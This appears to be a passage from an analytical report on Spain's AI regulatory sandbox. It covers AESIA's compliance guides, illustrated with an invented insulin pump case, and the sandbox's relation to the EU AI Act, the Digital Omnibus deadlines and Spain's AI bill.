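Several guides use the same few invented cases. One is a smart insulin pump, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. It tracks a patient's blood sugar, pulse, activity and blood oxygen, and a model uses the data to predict the trend and set the dose. The steps below follow AESIA's advice in several guides, but the scores and checklist entries are illustrative.

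In Guide 5, on risk, AESIA compares two faults in the pump. Misreading the measurements that determine the dose would endanger the patient's life, while failing to send a monthly report to the patient's phone would do much less direct harm. AESIA recommends a very low risk appetite for such a product. On its 15-point scale, a low risk appetite is about 3.

If the manufacturer rates the impact of a fatal overdose at 5, the maximum, the risk scores 5 and exceeds the limit even at the lowest probability, 1. More reliable sensors can't bring the score within the limit, because they only lower the probability. The manufacturer must also reduce the harm a wrong reading can cause, for example by capping how much insulin the pump can deliver in an hour.

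In Guide 6, on human oversight, a doctor approves or adjusts each dose proposed by a pump before the patient takes it. During a forced error test, the pump proposes a dose that does not suit the patient's blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose.

This contradicts Guide 2, where the pump delivers insulin automatically. A pump that keeps adjusting the dose cannot wait for a doctor each time, and Article 14 does not require it to. The article requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The manufacturer of an automatic pump would mainly need advice on alarms, dose limits and overrides, so the example would help it less than it should.

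The system logs the dose it proposed and the dose the doctor approved. If something goes wrong, investigators can see whether the doctor corrected the system, overlooked its mistake or introduced a new one. The manufacturer must report an incident that causes serious harm. AESIA explains in Guide 14 that the hospital must report it if it cannot reach the manufacturer.

**Checklist.** There are twelve Excel checklists, one for each requirement that AESIA wants companies to check. Each row pairs a measure with a paragraph of the Act. The company enters how difficult the measure seems and picks one of eight levels, L1 to L8, for how far it has got. The spreadsheet then fills in what remains to be done. For the pump, some of the rows might look like this:

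| Measure | Article | Current state | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each dose | 14(4)(d) | Documented and implemented | L5 | None; adaptation complete |
| Stop mechanism | 14(4)(e) | Implemented, not documented | L6 | Document |
| Forced error mode | 14(4)(b) | Neither | L1 | Document and implement |
| Log of proposed and approved doses | 12 | Documented, implementation under way | L4 | Implement |

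The manufacturer then schedules these actions in an adaptation plan. It would probably start with the log, which is already under way, and allow more time for the forced error mode. Documenting the stop mechanism should be a small job.

The checklist is simple to use, but it records only whether a measure exists. The pump would count as fully adapted on medical approval even if doctors accepted every dose without checking it. A company can also choose L8, "measure not necessary", without having to enter anything more in the spreadsheet. In the sandbox, SEDIA was there to question such answers, but a company using the file alone has to check its own.

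### Invented cases and missing fields

The guides use an insulin pump as an example, but none of the twelve participants made one. AESIA (2025) states in the English edition of Guide 6 that the examples "do not respond to real experiences". Inventing them was a sensible way to protect trade secrets, and it let AESIA cover fields that no participant had worked in.

One of the five cases in Guide 2 is a system that estimates the likelihood that a report made at a police station is false. AESIA uses it to explain a "substantial modification", a change that can require a new conformity assessment. Police would make such a change if they began using the system to judge suspects' statements. The example explains the law well, but no police system went through the sandbox, and an error by this one could lead officers to dismiss a genuine victim.

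The case of a system that assesses families' applications for financial aid has a similar weakness, because no participant worked on welfare benefits.

### Legal status

The guides are not binding, and following them creates no presumption of conformity. That presumption comes from following harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt if the standards are missing or inadequate.

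The difference between following the guides and applying harmonised standards or common specifications matters most for biometrics. AESIA (2025) explains in Guide 1 that providers of biometric systems can choose to assess themselves if they have applied either the standards or the specifications. A facial recognition company that followed all sixteen guides but applied neither would still need an outside assessor. Providers in the other sensitive fields of Annex III assess themselves whether or not they have applied them.

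AESIA offers the guides as help until the standards are ready. In Guide 16 it predicts that the standards will set out what companies must do and the more detailed guides will explain how. If so, the guides could stay useful for years, provided they agree with the standards. Guide 5 refers to prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, but the published draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), came out in May, five months after the guide. Companies that have built their risk management on Guide 5 will need to check it against the final standard.

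### Reception

Most of the published reactions come from law firms, and they are favourable. Alston & Bird called the guides highly detailed and particularly useful for companies that make, sell or use regulated systems. Covington described them as a practical roadmap and grouped them with official guidance in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer began a series of summaries with *New AESIA Guidelines To Support Compliance With The AI Act* (Valín, 2026) and later combined all sixteen guides in a single English document.

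This praise is weak evidence of the guides' quality, because the firms sell compliance advice and their notes describe the guides without testing them on a real system. Detailed assessments by companies or independent researchers seem scarce.

The most obvious objection to the guides is that they burden small firms, which the project set out to help. AESIA advises readers new to risk management to go through Guide 5 twice, the second time with the Excel file. The ministry responds that the guides are modular, with different levels of detail for different companies. AESIA adds in Guide 6 that small firms may submit simplified technical documentation on a form the Commission is to provide. Both points help, but a firm without a compliance department still has to work out which measures it can skip. It would probably do best to start with the checklists, which include short questions about each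 measure, and turn to the long guides only where it finds a gap.

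## Effect on how the AI Act is carried out

Spain meant the sandbox to influence how the AI Act works in practice in Spain and across the EU. In its closing statement, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública called the project the third milestone in Spain's leadership on AI, after the country's work on the Act during its Council presidency and the creation of AESIA. Most of the evidence that the sandbox had an effect beyond its participants comes from the ministry and AESIA, which have an interest in finding one.

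The sandbox came too late to shape the Act itself, including the requirement that every member state have an AI sandbox. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained rules on sandboxes, more than a year before the Spanish sandbox was presented in Brussels.

### The sandboxes in Articles 57 and 58

Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. It can set one up alone or with other states, or join an existing one that offers equivalent coverage. The provider agrees a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* gives the conditions for access. These sandboxes differ from the Spanish one in several ways:

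| Feature | Spanish sandbox | Sandboxes under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exit documents | Proof of participation and an evaluation report; the self-assessment has no outside effect | Written proof and an exit report, which authorities and assessors must take positively into account |
| Fines | No protection | None under the Act if the provider keeps to the plan and follows guidance in good faith |
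| Liability for harm | Stays with participants | Stays with participants |
| Real-world testing | No special rules | Possible, with agreed safeguards |
| Small firms | Free for all participants; extra points in selection | Free, apart from exceptional costs |
| Other regulators | Observers, if SEDIA invites them | Must take part where the system falls within their remit |
| Public reporting | One report, with no deadline | Annual reports and a final report |

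For a company, the most valuable difference between the Spanish sandbox and one set up under Article 57 is probably the exit documents. Under Article 57, a provider can use them in its conformity assessment, and the assessor must take them into account with the aim of speeding up the procedure. The eleven Spanish diplomas are unlikely to qualify, because SEDIA awarded them under a national decree rather than Article 57. A company could still show an assessor its evaluation report, but the assessor would not have to take it into account.

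The protection can also cover fines under other laws. Suppose a company like Herta Security tested facial recognition in an Article 57 sandbox, with the data protection agency supervising and giving guidance. If the company followed that guidance, the agency could not fine it under data protection law for what it did there. The agency also took part in the Spanish sandbox, but the company had no such protection there.

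Spain could hardly have offered immunity from the Act's high-risk rules, because they did not yet apply and nobody could be fined for breaking them. This limits what other countries can learn from its experience, because SEDIA never had to decide, as they do, how much guidance an authority can safely give when that guidance may protect a company from a fine.

The same is true of real-world testing. Article 58 requires the authority and the participant to agree on safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights before such a test, but the decree had no procedure for approving trials on the public. At the closing event, González Veracruz praised the participants for making the project "much more than a theoretical exercise", although AESIA's Guide 16 calls it a theoretical testing environment. Some of the systems may already have been in use, but ordinary use is not a supervised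 experiment.

Spain's admission rules would also need changing. Article 57 describes sandboxes for systems not yet on the market or in service, but SEDIA accepted products already on sale. A company might get round this by entering a substantially changed version as a new system. Article 58 also requires sandboxes to "keep up with demand", but SEDIA had only twelve places for 44 applications. It did better on speed, announcing its final selection twelve weeks after applications closed. The Act allows three months from the application.

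### The implementing act

The Commission must settle the remaining details in an implementing act, a binding set of rules adopted under the AI Act. These details cover how participants are selected, the sandbox plan, exit reports and the terms for participants. The preliminary draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (European Commission, 2025), was open for public comment until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The Commission consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on 16 February, and the EDPS (2026) issued formal comments on 6 March.

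*AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), by the European Parliamentary Research Service, noted that the implementing act was still missing on 1 April, four months before the sandbox rules were due to apply. In July, an amendment to Article 58 added governance, including the role of data protection authorities, to the subjects the act must cover, so the draft may have needed more work.

Spain could have influenced the Commission's draft implementing regulation through the European AI Board, which brings together the member states. A sub-group of the Board supports the Commission in drafting it, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, and Spain has a seat on the Board and practical experience to offer. Similarities between the draft and the Spanish sandbox would be weak evidence that anyone had used that experience, because Article 58 already dictates much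 of the content. The draft makes participation free for small firms but lets authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, whereas SEDIA charged no participants, including Airbus.

### Commission guidelines and European standards

AESIA's strongest claim of influence appears on the web page for the Spanish guides, where it writes that they "will provide a basis for the Commission's working group" as it draws up European guides. This is plausible because the Commission helped to launch the sandbox and has to write guidelines on the same high-risk requirements, for which sixteen finished guides would be a convenient starting point. But AESIA is predicting how someone else will use its work. A reference to the guides in the Commission's guidelines or preparatory papers would be better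 evidence.

Even a reference to the guides would not show that the tests had influenced the Commission. The guides draw on general good practice in the software industry, so the Commission could copy a useful page on logging without learning anything from the twelve systems tested. To trace a recommendation back to the tests, the Commission would need the participants' reports or a comparison of the preliminary and final guides. The decree allows SEDIA to share reports on results with relevant authorities, so the Commission may know more than the public does.

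Standards could have a larger effect than guidelines, because following them creates a presumption of conformity. Article 30 of the BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* requires SEDIA to set up channels with Spanish, European and international standards bodies to help write standards based on the sandbox and to try out existing or draft ones.

The published documents show that the standards influenced the guides. Guide 5, for example, refers to the draft standard on risk management. It is harder to show that the guides influenced the standards, and this would have been difficult because the draft came out only a month before the sandbox closed. Lessons from the final phases could only have been submitted as comments on a nearly complete text. Spain could have sent such comments through UNE, its national standards body.

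### Poland, Lithuania and other states

In September 2026, AESIA hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania at its headquarters in A Coruña. The visit was part of an EU project to improve how the three countries implement the AI Act. The Commission had chosen the project from more than 300 proposals. The officials learned about Spain's experience with the Act and AESIA's approach to supervision, governance and support for companies, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026).

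This is good evidence that other governments want to hear from AESIA, but much weaker evidence of the sandbox's influence, since the article does not mention the sandbox. The account also comes from AESIA, and the project's title lists Spain among the countries whose implementation needs improving. The evidence would be more convincing if Poland or Lithuania later adopted Spain's gap analysis or checklists.

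When the sandbox closed, the ministry described it as open to participation and monitoring by other member states, but named none that had taken part. The decree allowed foreign authorities to cooperate, although providers had to be based in Spain. Another member state could in principle have met its duty under Article 57 by joining the sandbox. That option ended, at least for now, when the sandbox closed fourteen months before the deadline.

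### The Digital Omnibus

The EU moved that deadline, originally 2 August 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates the Council's decision to 29 June 2026. They became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in July. The main dates are now:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
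|---|---|---|
| National AI sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in the sensitive fields of Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties so that standards and support measures would be ready, as the European Parliament explains in its summary. The guides will therefore be useful as a stopgap for longer, provided AESIA updates them.

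The Digital Omnibus on AI also makes compliance less urgent for the eight systems that SEDIA selected from Annex III fields, such as Dedomena's credit rating and InfoJobs' ranking of applicants. They now have until December 2027, almost eighteen months after the sandbox ended. Some may have longer, because a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly, though separate rules apply to public authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Omnibus also clarifies the scope of this grace period.

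### The decree's expiry

The decree provided that it would last at most 36 months, from 10 November 2023 to 10 November 2026, or, "en su caso" (where applicable), until the AI Act applied in Spain.

The second is much harder to date, because the Act applies in stages. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Three readings of the decree are possible:

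- **The first rules to apply.** The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. On this reading, the decree lapsed before SEDIA had chosen the participants, and the entire trial ran without its legal basis.
- **The general date of application.** This was 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the closing event.
- **The high-risk duties.** These now start in December 2027, so the 36-month limit came first.

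The third reading best fits the decree's purpose, since Spain created the sandbox to try out the high-risk requirements in advance. SEDIA clearly did not accept the first reading, because it went ahead with the selection, which that reading would have ruled out. The choice between the second and third readings made no difference to the participants, who had finished by then.

Article 23 of the decree let SEDIA open new calls, but that power ended when the decree expired, in November 2026 at the latest unless the government extended the decree. The duty to publish a report of conclusions arguably survives, because it arose while the decree was in force. It would be hard to hold the ministry to that duty, however, because the decree has expired and set no deadline for the report.

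Spain still has two legal bases for a sandbox. The government can create test environments under Article 16 of the Startups Law, but it would need a new decree. Article 57 of the AI Act binds Spain directly but leaves the state to decide which authority runs the sandbox and with what resources. Spain, the first member state to launch a sandbox for the Act, now needs another by August 2027.

### The Spanish AI bill

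The government intends to fill this gap with a new law. It approved the bill on 26 May 2026, and parliament's official bulletin then published the text, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026). The bill is for an organic law, the type Spain requires for matters such as fundamental rights, so the lower house must pass it by an absolute majority. The governing coalition did not have an absolute majority on its own when the government approved the bill.

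The ministry said at the closing event that the bill would allow additional AI sandboxes. Only two kinds of authority could create them, each within the sector it supervises: market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the outside assessors. The Bank of Spain, for instance, could run a sandbox for credit rating if the law makes it the supervisor of that sector. The new sandboxes might help fill the gaps in the first one, which tested nothing in education, policing, justice or migration, because a police or education authority knows the potential applicants and could design a call for applications around them.

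Every sandbox would also have to include the authorities responsible for policy in the sectors it covers and for the fundamental rights at stake. This clearly improves on the decree, under which other regulators attended only if SEDIA invited them. It also partly meets CECU's request for stronger protection of the people affected, although public authorities would still speak for them.

The ministry presents these provisions as a continuation of the first sandbox, and they are the project's best-documented effect so far. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Article 57 requires Spain to have at least one sandbox and to involve the data protection authority where a system uses personal data. The additional sandboxes run by sector regulators are a better sign that the government valued the experience, because the Act permits them but does not require them.

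AESIA plans to open new calls under the bill. This order is sensible because a call under the new law could offer the exit documents and protection from fines that the first call lacked. But it makes the timing depend on when parliament passes the bill. The first sandbox started in April 2025, about seventeen months after its decree was published in November 2023. With a similar delay, Spain would miss the 2027 deadline even if parliament had passed the law in the autumn of 2026.

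### The case for permanent sandboxes

Some people in the industry want something more lasting than a series of national calls. Hidalgo (2026), director of AI at the Spanish digital business association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* for a stable system with a common European design. He believes it would help institutions retain what they learn from supervision, help complex technologies reach the market, and give companies better support without relaxing the rules. He also suggests that Spain could help define the system.

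Spain's sandbox was temporary, as were the EU recovery funds that paid for it. SEDIA spent almost three years preparing it, trained twelve providers and their partners, and recruited forty advisers before it closed. A permanent sandbox would keep its staff between calls and could follow participants after their products went on sale, when many of the problems appear.

The amended Article 57 allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. Under Article 58, taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the Union. This rule would remove a weakness of the Spanish model, in which even a successful self-assessment had no effect outside the programme.

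If every country has to recognise sandbox results from the others, a lenient authority can affect the whole market. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that national authorities may have unequal resources and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three main challenges. These conflict because a demanding sandbox needs more staff and attracts fewer companies. Common minimum standards for exit reports seem necessary before mutual recognition can work safely.

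On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a non-binding Council recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Member states have since agreed on common principles, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements. The Spanish AI sandbox offered none, so it provides little evidence about when exemptions are safe.

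### What twelve systems can show

Twelve varied systems were a reasonable choice for testing a guide, because a small trial can be enough to find its faults. If two competent companies misunderstand the same instruction, the authority should probably rewrite it without waiting for more companies to confirm the problem.

They are much weaker evidence that companies in general can comply. Even if all eleven systems that finished had passed a full conformity assessment and were a random sample of high-risk systems, the failure rate among all such systems could still be substantial. If it were 24%, the chance of eleven passes in a row would be about 5% (0.76^11). The sample was also far from random, because the companies volunteered and SEDIA chose most of them for their scores. The companies also had help that an ordinary company will not get.

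There is also no comparison group, so it is possible that the participants would have adapted just as well with the published guides alone, or with a consultant. The eight applicants that SEDIA rejected on ranking alone would make a fairly good one, since they met the minimum scores and wanted to take part. Once the high-risk duties apply, SEDIA could ask both groups what compliance cost them and how many problems their assessors found. The study would be cheap and useful to every government that has to open a sandbox by August 2027, though most would get the results after they had already started.
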